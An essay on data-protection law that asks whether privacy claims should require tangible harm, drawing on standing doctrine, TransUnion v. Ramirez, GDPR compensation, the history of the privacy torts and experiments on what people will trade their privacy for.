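# Privacy as Individual Choice or Social Value, and Whether Data-Protection Claims Should Require Tangible Harm

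## What a privacy claim must show, and what counts as harm

Data-protection law sets rules for how companies and public bodies collect, use, store and share information about people. Regulators enforce some of these rules, and people can enforce others by suing. But when a company breaks the rules, most of the people whose data it misused lose no money, and many never find out. Courts, legislatures and scholars disagree about whether these people should have a claim and what it would be worth.

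Part of the disagreement is about what privacy is. On one view, privacy is each person's choice about who knows what, so when a company ignores that choice, the injury is to that person. On another view, privacy is a shared good, like clean air, and damage to it may not show up in any one person's life. Rules on proof of harm fit the first view better, since a court normally hears a person's complaint about their own injury.

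### Kinds of harm and kinds of damages

Tangible harm is loss or injury that someone can see or price, such as lost money, damaged property, a lost job or a broken arm. Intangible harm has no direct price and includes distress, fear of later misuse, and loss of confidentiality or of control over one's data. U.S. federal courts accept both kinds in principle. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court gave damage to reputation and disclosure of private information as examples of intangible harms that can count.

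The legal scholar Ryan Calo, in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2010), distinguishes subjective from objective privacy harm. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception of being observed, such as the anxiety of tenants who learn that their landlord has been listening in. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person, as in identity theft. On this account, a privacy violation and a privacy harm can each occur without the other. Someone who wrongly believes in a surveillance campaign suffers harm even though nobody has violated their privacy. A Peeping Tom whom nobody notices does commit a violation, but Calo doubts that it causes a privacy harm.

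The Peeping Tom is the hard case for a harm requirement. Few people would conclude that the law should leave him alone. To act against him, the law must either count secret watching as a harm or let courts act on some wrongs without requiring harm. Much of the argument over data misuse is about whether the law should do either.

Damages, or money awards, also come in several kinds. Compensatory damages make up for what the claimant suffered, which the claimant usually has to prove. Nominal damages are a token sum, often one dollar, that marks the violation of a right. Statutory damages are a sum that a legislature fixes in advance for each violation or person, payable without proof of loss. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on the companies that compile credit files, sets them at $100 to $1,000 for a wilful breach. For unwanted telemarketing calls and faxes, they are $500 per violation,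 or $1,500 if the caller acted knowingly or wilfully, according to the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove in *Privacy Harms* (2022).

### Four points at which a court can demand harm

In US federal courts, a claimant must show harm to have standing, which is the right to bring a case. This requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which confines judges to "cases" and "controversies". The claimant must show a concrete injury, show that the defendant probably caused it, and ask for something that would help to remedy it. Justice Antonin Scalia once summarized this as the question "What's it to you?" A claimant who fails to meet these requirements loses before the judge considers whether the company broke the law. State courts are not subject to Article III, as Citron and Solove point out, so a complaint that fails in federal court may survive in state court.

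Harm can also be an element of the claim, meaning something a claimant must prove to win. For breach of contract, American courts typically require economic loss. In *Rudgayzer v. Yahoo!* (2012), a federal court in California held that disclosing personal information, without actual harm, could not support a contract claim. A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress requires severe distress. Legislatures can omit the harm requirement, as Congress did in its laws on wiretapping, stored electronic communications and video-rental records.

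The law can drop harm as an element of a privacy claim without allowing every grievance. The Australian Law Reform Commission's discussion paper *Seriousness and proof of damage* proposed a privacy claim that would be "actionable per se", or available without proof of damage, because a serious invasion of privacy mostly causes emotional distress, which the law has not traditionally treated as "actual damage". Courts would instead ask whether the invasion was serious, and could judge that by its likely effect on a person of ordinary sensibilities in the claimant's position. The Commission expected this threshold, together with a requirement of fault, to keep out trivial claims.

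A claimant who gets past both of these obstacles may still collect nothing, because the court may require proof of harm again when it sets damages. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the US Department of Labor had improperly disclosed the Social Security numbers of people seeking benefits for black lung disease. The lead claimant described being "torn . . . all to pieces". The Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' records, provides a minimum award, but the Supreme Court held that only people who prove actual damages can receive it. In 2012 the Court added that distress alone does not count as actual damages under the act. Citron and Solove argue that the two rulings effectively nullified the enforcement mechanism Congress had built. In a passage from *Doe* that Calo quotes, the Court defended its reading by saying that Congress wanted to avoid "giveaways" to people with only "abstract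 injuries".

Finally, in a class action, one person or a few sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a court must decide whether every member must have been harmed or only those who sue. Since *TransUnion*, every member must have been harmed to recover individual damages in federal court. This is hard to show when the harm is distress, which varies from person to person, and proving it for each member can easily cost more than the claims are worth. A class whose members all suffered the same harm is far easier to handle, but that requires a definition of harm that does not depend on how each member felt.

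A legal system can require proof of harm for one purpose but not for another. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, lets claimants seek fixed sums in damages without proving loss, but a federal court will dismiss the claim if they have no concrete injury.

### Trespass, libel and the presumption of damage

The law allowed some claims without proof of loss long before computers existed. A person who walks across someone else's field without permission commits trespass even if they do no damage. Solove and Citron, in *Standing and Privacy Harms* (2021), quote Justice Clarence Thomas as saying that a landowner traditionally "needed only to allege the violation". Thomas added that the first US Congress let copyright holders sue for statutory damages even if they could show no monetary loss.

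There was a practical reason for this in disputes over land and water. A neighbour who unlawfully diverted a stream for twenty years could acquire a right to go on doing it. A suit for nominal damages let the owner have a court confirm their rights before any loss occurred. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts this history in *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), including the time judges took to settle the wider rule. Early English courts wanted proof of monetary damage in every case. In *Ashby v. White* (1703), a suit over the denial of a vote, the majority rejected the claim partly because the claimant had shown no such damage. Lord Holt dissented, writing that "every injury imports a damage", and the House of Lords took his side. Later courts awarded nominal damages for wrongs as small as a bank's one-day delay in paying a cheque.

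In *Uzuegbunam*, college officials had stopped a student from speaking about religion on campus. The college dropped its policy after the student sued, leaving only a request for nominal damages. The justices held, eight to one, that such a request can satisfy the remedy part of standing. Thomas wrote for the majority that a contrary rule would favour small economic rights over important rights that are hard to value in money, such as the right to vote.

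The case gives privacy claimants only limited help, because both sides accepted that the student had suffered an injury. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether every breach of a legal duty counts as an injury. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, read the history differently, and the majority conceded that courts had not universally followed Lord Holt's rule.

In libel, the publication of a damaging falsehood in writing, the claimant must show that the statement reached someone else. Judges then generally presume harm to reputation, because such harm is likely but hard to measure or prove. In trespass, by contrast, loss is irrelevant. Anyone who wants to apply these rules to personal data has to choose between them. The trespass model treats a person's data as a territory with a boundary. The libel model requires an argument that misuse of data usually hurts people, which is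 partly a question of fact.

### From the right to be let alone to data protection

American privacy claims go back to *The Right to Privacy*, an article published in December 1890 by two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. Newspapers had turned gossip into a trade, and new cameras could photograph people without their knowledge. Warren and Brandeis (1890) argued that existing law already allowed judges to respond. English courts had stopped people from publishing other people's private letters and, in one case, a description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. The judges said they were protecting property, but Warren and Brandeis thought this could not be right. If a man notes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife, the note has no literary value, and he wants to protect the fact itself. They concluded that the courts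 were enforcing a broader right "to be let alone", a phrase they took from Judge Thomas Cooley.

They proposed damages for injured feelings, modeled on defamation law, even without "special damage", meaning a specific loss that the claimant can prove. But they would have required special damage for merely spoken gossip, because they thought the injury would ordinarily be trifling and free speech mattered more.

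The article contains both of today's competing views of privacy. Warren and Brandeis argue that each individual has the right to decide how far to share thoughts and feelings. They also blame gossip for lowering social standards and morality, a harm that reaches well beyond the people in the story. They supported the idea of a criminal law but did not develop a separate remedy for that wider harm, writing that society's protection "must come mainly through a recognition of the rights of the individual".

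Courts were slow to follow. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by a young woman whose picture a flour company had used in its advertising. After a public outcry the state legislature passed a law allowing such claims, and in 1905 the Supreme Court of Georgia recognised one on almost identical facts. By 1960 there were more than three hundred privacy cases, and William Prosser, the leading American scholar of torts (civil wrongs other than breach of contract), sorted them into four kinds:

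- intrusion upon a person's seclusion or private affairs;
- public disclosure of embarrassing private facts;
- publicity that places a person in a false light;
- appropriation of a person's name or likeness.

Prosser then wrote the four torts into the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges rely on heavily. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977), an intruder is liable for the intrusion itself, even if nobody publishes or uses what the intruder learned. The intrusion must be intentional and highly offensive to a reasonable person. The private-facts tort applies only if the information reaches the public at large, so telling one person or a small group is not enough. FindLaw's *Invasion of Privacy Damages and Recovery* notes that the *Restatement* lists harm to the privacy interest separately from mental distress,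 so in principle a claimant can recover for both the invasion and the distress.

Citron and Solove report that courts tend to presume harm in these four torts, so harm is rarely the obstacle. The obstacle is that the torts hardly apply to the routine collection and use of personal data. Richards and Solove (2010), in *Prosser's Privacy Law*, partly blame Prosser, who gave the field order and legitimacy but kept it from developing beyond four narrow categories.

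Legislators instead regulated what the holders of data do. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit agency must follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate, show consumers their files on request, and send them a summary of their rights. An agency could break all three duties without harming anyone. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) likewise requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, and its Article 82 gives a right to compensation for damage, including non-material damage.

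Regulators can often act on a breach without showing that it harmed anyone, but they have limited staff and money. Citron and Solove report that in one year the US Federal Communications Commission received 47,704 complaints under the telemarketing law and issued 23 citations. Much of the enforcement therefore falls to private claimants, who are the most likely to be asked to prove harm.

### Twenty million users and no financial loss

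Suppose a company trains an AI assistant on the private chats of 20 million users. The users did not consent, and the company has no other lawful basis for the training. No user can show a financial loss. Some are distressed when they find out, some do not mind, and many never find out.

Whether any of the users would have standing is open to argument. They can say that the company took something private and used it for its own ends. The company can reply that it already held the chats and that nothing has happened to anyone since. The claim the users bring determines whether they must prove harm. A suit for breach of the company's privacy policy could fail for lack of harm, while a suit under a statute with no harm requirement would go ahead.

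The choice of rule matters most for the amount of damages. Compensation for proven financial loss would be zero. Nominal damages of one dollar each would total $20 million. Fixed sums on the scale of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which does not itself cover these chats, would total between $2 billion and $20 billion. A court would still have to decide who belongs in the class, which depends on whether a user who lost sleep over the training and a user who never knew of it have suffered the same injury, or whether only one of them has suffered any.

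## Privacy as individual choice

Whether a user who lost sleep and a user who never knew have suffered the same injury depends on what privacy protects. One influential view is that it protects each person's control over who learns what about them. The American scholar Alan Westin gave this view its best-known form in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), a response to public alarm over new surveillance techniques. His full definition, quoted in *Re-reading Westin* (Austin, 2019), begins with people's claim to determine for themselves "when, how, and to what extent" others receive information about them. In *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (2003), Westin still defined privacy as an individual's claim to determine what others should know about them.

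Other writers of the period also tied privacy to control. The legal philosopher Charles Fried wrote in 1970 that privacy is "the control we have over information about ourselves", and not simply other people's ignorance of us. Fried thought it would be a joke to speak of the privacy of a man alone on a desert island, because such a man has nobody to admit or keep out. The law professor Arthur Miller wrote in 1971 that an effective right of privacy rests on "the individual's ability to control the circulation of information relating to him".

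None of them thought that people want as much secrecy as possible. Westin thought that people want to join in social life as much as they want to withdraw from it, and that each person keeps adjusting the balance. Austin explains how this makes privacy different from an interest such as bodily integrity, which people always want. Because too much privacy can be as bad for someone as too little, and the right amount differs from person to person, many definitions of privacy rely on choice.

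The case for letting individuals decide starts from the fact that people differ in what they want to keep private. One person with cancer writes about it online, and another tells nobody at work. A court or regulator that set one rule for both would have to decide whose preference was more sensible, usually without knowing the reasons for it. *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, a chapter of the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone's book *The Privacy Fallacy*, describes how the staffing company Randstad turned down April Cox after a drug test revealed methadone, which she was taking to recover from a past addiction. Someone writing a general rule on workplace drug tests could easily overlook that reason for refusing one. Cofone is a leading critic of consent-based privacy law, but he still wants applicants to have more choice, such as being able to offer references or a trial period instead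 of taking a test.

Economists have a similar argument. Bambauer (2024) argues in *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law* that the law should give people a veto over the use of a resource when they know best how to use it, bargaining is easy, and their decisions do not cause serious harm to others. Bambauer denies that personal data meet these conditions, but if they did, individual consent would direct data to their most valuable uses without officials having to identify them.

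### Notice and consent

Lawmakers turned the idea of control into rules in the 1970s. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published a report on computerized records. One of its principles was that people must be able to stop an organization that obtained their information for one purpose from using it for another without their consent. The report's Fair Information Practice Principles spread to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, then into legislation in Europe, Canada, Japan and many other places.

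The committee did not believe that individuals should have complete control. Bambauer quotes a passage in which the committee refused to give the person described in a record "a unilateral role" in decisions about that record, because institutions also have an interest in it. In 1977 a successor commission dropped the word "consent" from the corresponding principle and called only for "limits" on disclosure. Congress nevertheless made consent central to its laws on government files, credit reports, health records and electronic communications, with long lists of exceptions.

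Under the system that resulted, a company tells people what it will do with their data, and they choose whether to accept. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, mostly checks whether companies keep the promises in their privacy policies and pays much less attention to what those promises are. The GDPR is stricter. A company that wants to reuse data for a new purpose needs fresh consent unless another legal ground applies. Bambauer notes that courts and regulators interpret one such ground, "legitimate interests", narrowly. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that it did not cover Meta's use of personal data for behavioural advertising.

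Lawyers still disagree about whether a privacy policy is a notice or a contract. A notice tells people how the company will use data it already had the right to use, while a contract gives the company that right only once the user agrees. Cofone finds the contract reading closer to the law, since companies are no longer free to do as they like with data. But under that reading, American claimants would face contract law's economic-loss requirement.

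### What the control view implies about harm

If privacy is control, a company injures people as soon as it uses their data without permission. Bambauer, who opposes this model, says that under it, loss of control is "a harm in itself", like the loss of property. The model resembles the old rule on trespass, under which a landowner could sue without proving damage. Similarly, a voter whom officials turn away from the polls has a complaint even if the voter's candidate wins. In the example of the AI assistant trained on private chats, all 20 million users would have the same injury, including those who never found out and those who would have agreed if asked. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since accepted, under the GDPR, that loss of control can itself be damage.

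The same view also gives companies their best defence. A right to decide includes the right to consent, and a user who clicked "I agree" has arguably used it. Consent then defeats the claim, as it did in a voiceprint suit against Meta. Even without consent, a company can argue that if privacy matters because people's preferences differ, their losses must differ too. A user who posts their chats for anyone to read has lost less than one who confided an illness. A court that followed this reasoning would require each claimant to prove what the misuse meant to them, which few class actions could survive.

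Whether denying users a choice about their data automatically harms them depends on why choice matters. People who value having the decision, whatever they would have decided, can say that a company that denies users this choice wrongs them all equally. Others defend choice only because it tends to give people what they want, and they have little reason to compensate a user who wanted what the company did. Even the first view leaves open how much compensation is due, and it might be no more than nominal damages.

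### Gift cards, pizza and coffee vouchers

One way to find out what people lose when they lose privacy would be to look at what they will trade it for. In one early survey, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, yet almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. Researchers call this gap between stated concern and behaviour the privacy paradox. Some conclude from it that people do not value privacy much.

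Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, tested whether behaviour reveals a stable value for privacy. At a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, research assistants offered 349 women a gift card for completing a short survey. One card was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases to the shopper's name. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

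| What the shopper faced | Share ending with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the anonymous $10 card, could swap | 52.1% |
| Chose freely, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose freely, identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Held the identified $12 card, could swap | 9.7% |

Every shopper in the table could leave with either card, so a person with a fixed price for privacy should have made the same choice in each group. Instead, about half of those who started with the anonymous card refused to give it up for $2, while fewer than one in ten of those who started with the other card would pay $2 to switch. Confusion does not explain the gap, because 95.7% of a check group took the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one. The order in which the assistants described the cards also seemed to matter, though that result was only marginally significant.

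A court that wants to price a lost choice about privacy could reach very different figures from the same survey. In *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access. At those medians, one month's use of 20 million people's data would be worth $100 million or $1.6 billion. The higher figure makes more sense if users had the right to withhold the data, and the lower one if they have to buy privacy. The court would therefore have to decide who held the right before it could use the survey. Even then, it would be relying on answers to a hypothetical question.

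Students at MIT gave up privacy for even less. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first circulated in 2017, that was part of the launch of a digital wallet to thousands of students. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a pizza to share with those friends. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The order in which the researchers listed the wallets also affected which one students adopted, often against their stated views on privacy, and reassuring but irrelevant information made students more willing to give data away.

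The pizza result is weak evidence of how much people value their own privacy, because the addresses belonged to the students' friends. It is better evidence of a gap in the control view, because the students made a decision about information in which their friends had the interest.

The newest experiment, reported in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026), tested two explanations for why people disclose personal information so readily. If the cause is temptation, people who know their weakness should want to commit themselves early, as dieters do when they keep junk food out of the house. If the cause is uncertainty about what will happen to the data, people should prefer to wait and learn more.

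Cofone offered 357 Americans a Starbucks voucher, worth $7 if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink and $5 if they did not. They could choose immediately or wait a week for details of the website, and all the vouchers arrived at the same time. In the control group, 21.8% waited. In a second group, where waiting cost a dollar, 14.4% waited. In a third group, where choosing immediately cost a dollar, 60.8% waited and only 10% paid to choose the private voucher immediately. Cofone concludes that uncertainty explains more than temptation does.

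The support for this is modest. Seventeen people paid a dollar to keep their options open and twelve paid a dollar to commit to privacy, a difference that could easily be chance. The jump to 60.8% is much larger, but people in that group also earned an extra dollar by waiting, so even someone with no interest in privacy had a reason to wait. The disclosure was also deliberately harmless, and people may behave differently with medical records.

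### Do these choices measure the value of privacy?

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), Daniel Solove argues that the paradox rests on a mistake, because the experiments record decisions about particular data in a particular setting, while surveys measure attitudes toward privacy in general. A shopper who lets researchers see what she buys with $12 has judged that risk to be small, but she has not put a price on her medical history. Solove adds that people can value having a choice, and value other people having it, even when they trade their own data away. If that is right, someone who never got to choose may have lost something, even if people in experiments accept a low price for their data.

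The experiments also leave out much of what companies do with data. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*, a study in *Management Science*, argues that earlier work measured people's concern about who gets access to their data but largely missed their concern about resale. People may also disclose data despite caring about privacy. *Data Privacy and Digital Demand*, by Long Chen and colleagues, notes that some writers attribute disclosure to resignation, because managing one's own privacy is too much work. Bambauer reports that an earlier version of that study found that the users most concerned about privacy were also the most interested in digital services, and so granted more permissions.

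Cofone argues more broadly that people lack the information and options that a real choice needs. He cites an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading the privacy policy of every site and app a person uses would take 244 hours a year. In another study, fewer than 5% of people read them. Cofone argues that reading them would not help much, because they are vague and companies can change them unilaterally. Even with an ordinary form contract, such as one for a phone plan, customers know roughly what they will give up and get. But someone who buys shoes may not know that the shop will sell their details to a data broker, and they never get to bargain with the broker. Cofone would rely less on consent and more on liability for harm.

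Austin compares choices about privacy to choices about food. In a neighbourhood where no shop sells fresh vegetables, residents still choose what to eat, but better nutritional labels will not give them a healthy diet. Similarly, a clear privacy policy is of little use to someone who cannot find a service that collects less data. Austin still draws on Westin. On Austin's reading, Westin thought that people choose between disclosure and some state of privacy, such as solitude or anonymity, so the law has to make sure those states are available.

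### Better defaults and better information

Defenders of consent can accept most of this and reply that the law has implemented consent badly. Regulators can forbid companies from hiding the option to refuse, and companies can explain more clearly what people are agreeing to and let them change their minds. In a 2026 article, Cofone partly agrees and calls for stronger transparency duties, more accessible policies and a right to have data erased later, once the risks are clearer.

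The evidence that better information helps people make privacy choices is poor. Cofone's book chapter cites studies in which simpler wording did not improve people's understanding or change their choices. Athey and colleagues likewise found that telling students more about the trade-offs did not bring their behaviour closer to their stated preferences.

Changing how companies ask is more promising. In *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025), American volunteers installed a browser extension that showed them different cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask permission to track a visitor, and carried out their choices where it could. With a neutral banner, 65% accepted all cookies on websites the researchers assigned and 61% did so in their own browsing. Hiding the "reject all" button behind an extra click cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites and by 9.4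 points in their own browsing. Changing the buttons' colours or order had little effect. Many people closed the banner without choosing, and 52.2% of participants wrongly believed this rejected cookies; most American websites treat it as acceptance.

The researchers then estimated what different rules would be worth to users. Removing the manipulation and treating a closed banner as acceptance of cookies was worth about $0.60 a week per user compared with current American practice. Letting people set a preference once in their browser was worth $3.70 a week more than the best banner, mostly because it saved them time on repeated requests. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a later version of the paper, adds a follow-up survey in which separate American and European samples had similar attitudes to privacy and similar preferences about banners. The estimates cover only users' own choices and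 leave out any effect of one person's data on other people.

These results support the defenders' claim that consent can work better than it does now. But they weaken the argument that choice spares officials from ranking people's preferences, because someone has to decide what happens when a user closes the banner. The best banner in the study accepted cookies in that case, because most users would have accepted them. European practice treats silence as refusal, which did slightly worse on the researchers' measure but fits better with the idea that only the individual can give permission.

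The cookie experiment also shows that when a company obtains consent unfairly, the number of people with a claim depends on how harm is defined. Suppose a website hides its "reject" button and a court rules the resulting consent invalid. Most visitors would have accepted a neutral banner, and the hidden button changed the decision of fewer than one in five. If the injury is a frustrated preference, only that minority has a claim, and identifying them would be very hard. Every visitor who saw the banner has a claim if the injury is instead the loss of a fair chance to decide.

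## The case for requiring demonstrable injury

Supporters of an injury requirement would deny damages to most of those website visitors because they lost no money and would have accepted the cookies anyway. Some supporters accept only tangible harm, while others also accept intangible harm, such as distress, if the claimant can show that it happened.

Some arguments for requiring injury are about whether uninjured people should have a claim at all. Others are about how much companies might have to pay, and a cap on damages could address those without preventing anyone from suing.

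### Compensation without a loss

Courts award compensation to put claimants in the position they would have been in without the wrong. If the wrong left someone no worse off, no compensation is due, and any award is a windfall for the claimant or a punishment for the company.

The facts of *TransUnion* suit this argument. TransUnion, a credit agency, compared consumers' first and last names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and put an alert on the file of anyone whose name matched. A car dealership refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of his alert. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, but during the period at issue TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses. In the majority opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. There was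 no evidence that these people knew about the alerts, and many would have first learned that they had a claim to injury when they received a cheque compensating them for it.

Kavanaugh reasoned similarly about the risk that TransUnion might later send out the files. In his example, a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely has no claim for damages. The comparison is weaker for stolen data, because the woman knows the danger has passed, while someone whose Social Security number has leaked may not know that for years.

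The same issue arose in Europe after the Austrian postal service used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, and a man who found his supposed party insulting asked for €1,000. In October 2022 an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that the man had to demonstrate damage because compensation exists to remedy the consequences of a breach, according to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General Issues Opinion on Non-Material Damages for GDPR Breach* (2022).

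The best reply is that courts can do more than award compensation. A claimant who has lost nothing can still ask a judge to confirm that the company broke the law, or to order it to delete the data. The Advocate General himself thought that national courts could award symbolic sums under a different article of the GDPR, as the law firm Linklaters explains in *EU – Advocate General opinion suggests strict limits on GDPR compensation claims*. Some European countries also let courts take away a wrongdoer's profits, though the GDPR does not provide for this. So the argument justifies requiring proof of loss for compensation, but not for every remedy. It also holds only if people who never learn of a misuse have lost nothing, which anyone who sees loss of control as a harm will deny.

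### Who should punish rule-breaking

Damages without loss can be seen as a punishment, and supporters of an injury requirement want public officials to decide which companies deserve it. A regulator can overlook a technical breach, warn a small firm and spend its budget on the worst offenders, and it answers to an elected government. A private lawyer has more reason to pursue rich defendants with many violations.

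Kavanaugh illustrated this argument with a factory in Maine that pollutes a neighbour's land. The neighbour can sue, but someone in Hawaii cannot, even if Congress passes a law allowing it. Otherwise Congress could let almost anyone sue over almost any breach of federal law, and private claimants "are not accountable to the people". The Advocate General found a similar division in the GDPR, which deals with fines and compensation in separate articles. He thought paying people who had suffered no damage would amount to punitive damages, which the regulation does not mention.

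But *TransUnion, Article III, and Expanding the Judicial Role* (2022) points out that members of Congress are also accountable to the people, and that identifying people's rights is their job. The Hawaiian example is also weaker support for requiring proof of harm than it seems, because a rule that people may sue only over duties owed to them would exclude the person in Hawaii without requiring anyone to prove harm. That person has no connection with the polluted land, whereas TransUnion had put the alerts in the class members' own files.

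Some evidence also suggests that regulators and injured claimants together do not deter companies enough. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, described an earlier case against the same company, which had confused Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, with a woman on the Treasury list born in 1971. Cortez could prove her injury, and a jury awarded her $50,000 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $100,000. The jurors also added a handwritten note urging TransUnion to overhaul its practices. TransUnion still did not start comparing birth dates, so $150,000 was evidently not enough to change its behaviour. In Europe, Verfassungsblog's *Compensation for non-material damages under the GDPR* (2022) argued for a broad reading of the right to compensation, partly because people face so many barriers when they try to enforce data-protection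 law.

One company's conduct does not show that public enforcement generally fails. But the case for leaving punishment to regulators depends on how much they punish, and the US telemarketing regulator has issued few citations, which gives some reason to doubt that case.

### Small sums multiplied by millions

Legislatures fix damages in advance to make small claims worth bringing, and class actions serve the same purpose by pooling those claims. Scheuerman (2009), in *Due Process Forgotten*, argues that combining the two can deter companies far too much and expose them to "absurd" liability.

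A jury found that the marketing company ViSalus had made about 1.85 million unlawful telemarketing calls. At $500 a call, it owed $925 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits to Congress's Statutory Damages Authority* (2022) notes that the telemarketing law sets no ceiling on the total. The amount therefore depended on the number of calls, however little each one had bothered the person who answered.

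An injury requirement would not have helped ViSalus, because in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the intangible injury from an unwanted call as concrete, so the class had standing. The court then told the trial court to consider whether the total damages were unconstitutional under a 1919 test that forbids awards "wholly disproportioned" to the offence. In a similar case, another trial court had already cut damages from $500 to $10 a call, reducing the total from $1.6 billion to about $32.4 million. The National Law Review reports that an appeals court upheld the reduction. In both cases the claimants kept their claim, and the argument was only about the amount.

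An injury requirement also does not affect the amount each person receives. The *TransUnion* jury awarded every class member more than $7,300, most of it in punitive damages. Excluding the 6,332 people without a concrete harm reduced the number of payments but did not settle whether that amount was reasonable for the other 1,853.

Legislatures can also cap damages themselves. The US Truth in Lending Act limits a company's liability in a class action to $1 million or 1% of its net worth, whichever is less. Divided among the AI assistant's 20 million users, that would be at most five cents each, while paying each user $10 would take $200 million. A very low cap could discourage lawyers from taking the case. But the fear of ruinous totals, which Illinois's biometric data law has revived, is still a reason to limit damages rather than to require proof of injury.

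### Lawyers and serial claimants

When the members of a class have suffered no harm, they have little reason to supervise their lawyers. The lawyers can then bring a weak case, threaten the company with a huge award and settle for a sum that mostly benefits themselves. The company may pay even if it has a good defence, because it cannot risk losing. Individuals can also look for breaches to exploit. In *Brillen Rottler*, a German optician accused a man of signing up for newsletters to claim compensation later.

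Business groups made a version of this complaint in *Popa v. Microsoft*. A woman sued on behalf of a proposed class after visiting a pet-supplies website that used Microsoft software to record how visitors moved around it. The US Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade association NetChoice and others filed a brief against "clever but harm-free litigation". In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the woman had no concrete injury. The law firm that wrote the brief announced the result in *Wiley-Represented Amicus Coalition Helps Strengthen Limits on Privacy Lawsuits* (2025), which takes the companies' side.

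An injury requirement would stop some of these cases, but it is a poor way to identify abuse. A million customers overcharged two dollars each have suffered tangible harm, yet they have no more reason to watch their lawyers than visitors to a pet-supplies website do. Judges can address the problem more directly by limiting lawyers' fees, examining settlements and rejecting manufactured claims. A lawyer who sues for the money may still stop a company from breaking the law. Whether that is worth the cost depends on how serious the breach is and whether a regulator would have acted.

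### The cost to useful data

Companies use personal data to catch fraud, assess borrowers and fund free services. If a mistake could bankrupt them, they might do less of this. Beales and Muris, both former senior officials at the Federal Trade Commission, describe the benefits in detail in *Choice or Consequences* (2008). They argue that credit reporting works only because people cannot opt out. If borrowers could choose what went into their files, some would leave out their missed payments, and lenders would face more defaults or lend less. Between 1970 and 2001, the share of the poorest fifth of American families with a credit card rose from 2% to 38%, which Beales and Muris attribute partly to credit reporting.

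They also cite a card issuer that added a basic identity check, which cut its losses from fraudulent applications by 13% and saved $18 million a year. They call such evidence anecdotal, and this example came from an executive at Experian, another large credit agency. *In Defense of Data* (Lenard and Rubin, 2010) likewise argues that commercial use of data online has brought consumers substantial benefits.

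Most of these benefits come from lawful uses of data, and a company that follows the rules does not need an injury requirement to protect it. The argument is stronger if the rules are so unclear that companies avoid lawful uses for fear of breaking them. In that case, clearer rules or a cap on damages would help. Credit reporting grew under a law that lets consumers sue over inaccurate files, so an industry can grow large despite some liability.

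Harm to users also counts, even when nobody can measure it. A paper from the Mercatus Center warns that stricter privacy regulation could reduce companies' incentive to offer free services, but concedes that the harm from disclosing personal information is highly uncertain. If companies never have to pay for harm that is hard to prove, they will use data even where the harm outweighs the benefit.

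*Privacy and Consumer Control* (2019), by Beales and Muris, argues against consent rules, not lawsuits. It rejects the idea that information about a purchase belongs solely to the customer. Beales and Muris want regulators to look at what happens to people when companies use or misuse their data, including physical harm, financial loss and "unwanted intrusions" such as a telemarketing call during dinner. By that standard, the people ViSalus called were injured, even though they lost no money.

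### Calo's limit on privacy harm

Some people dislike almost anything a company does with their data, so the word "harm" would mean very little if it covered every dislike. Jonathon Hauenschild, writing for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, says that "feeling offended is not an injury", though he would still hold companies liable for careless security and broken promises. The Advocate General thought that any breach of data-protection law leaves someone with bad feelings, so compensating people for mere displeasure would be hard to distinguish from compensating them without damage. But he left national courts to decide where to draw the line between displeasure and damage.

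Calo makes a more careful case for defining privacy harm, which he compares to a burn that a doctor has to distinguish from heartburn in order to treat it. A definition lets courts rule out harms that are not about privacy. He suggests, for example, that American rulings protecting contraception and abortion as matters of privacy were really about liberty or equality. A definition also helps courts recognise new privacy harms, such as those from the trade in lists of elderly people whom marketers expect to be less critical of sales offers.

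Calo's subjective harm, the perception of unwanted observation, ranges from slight unease at a security camera to severe distress. Observation here includes reading a report about someone or drawing conclusions from their data. The harm can come long after the event. In *De May v. Roberts* (1881), a doctor brought a friend to a birth, and the woman in labour took him for a medical assistant. She later learned the truth, and the court allowed her to recover damages.

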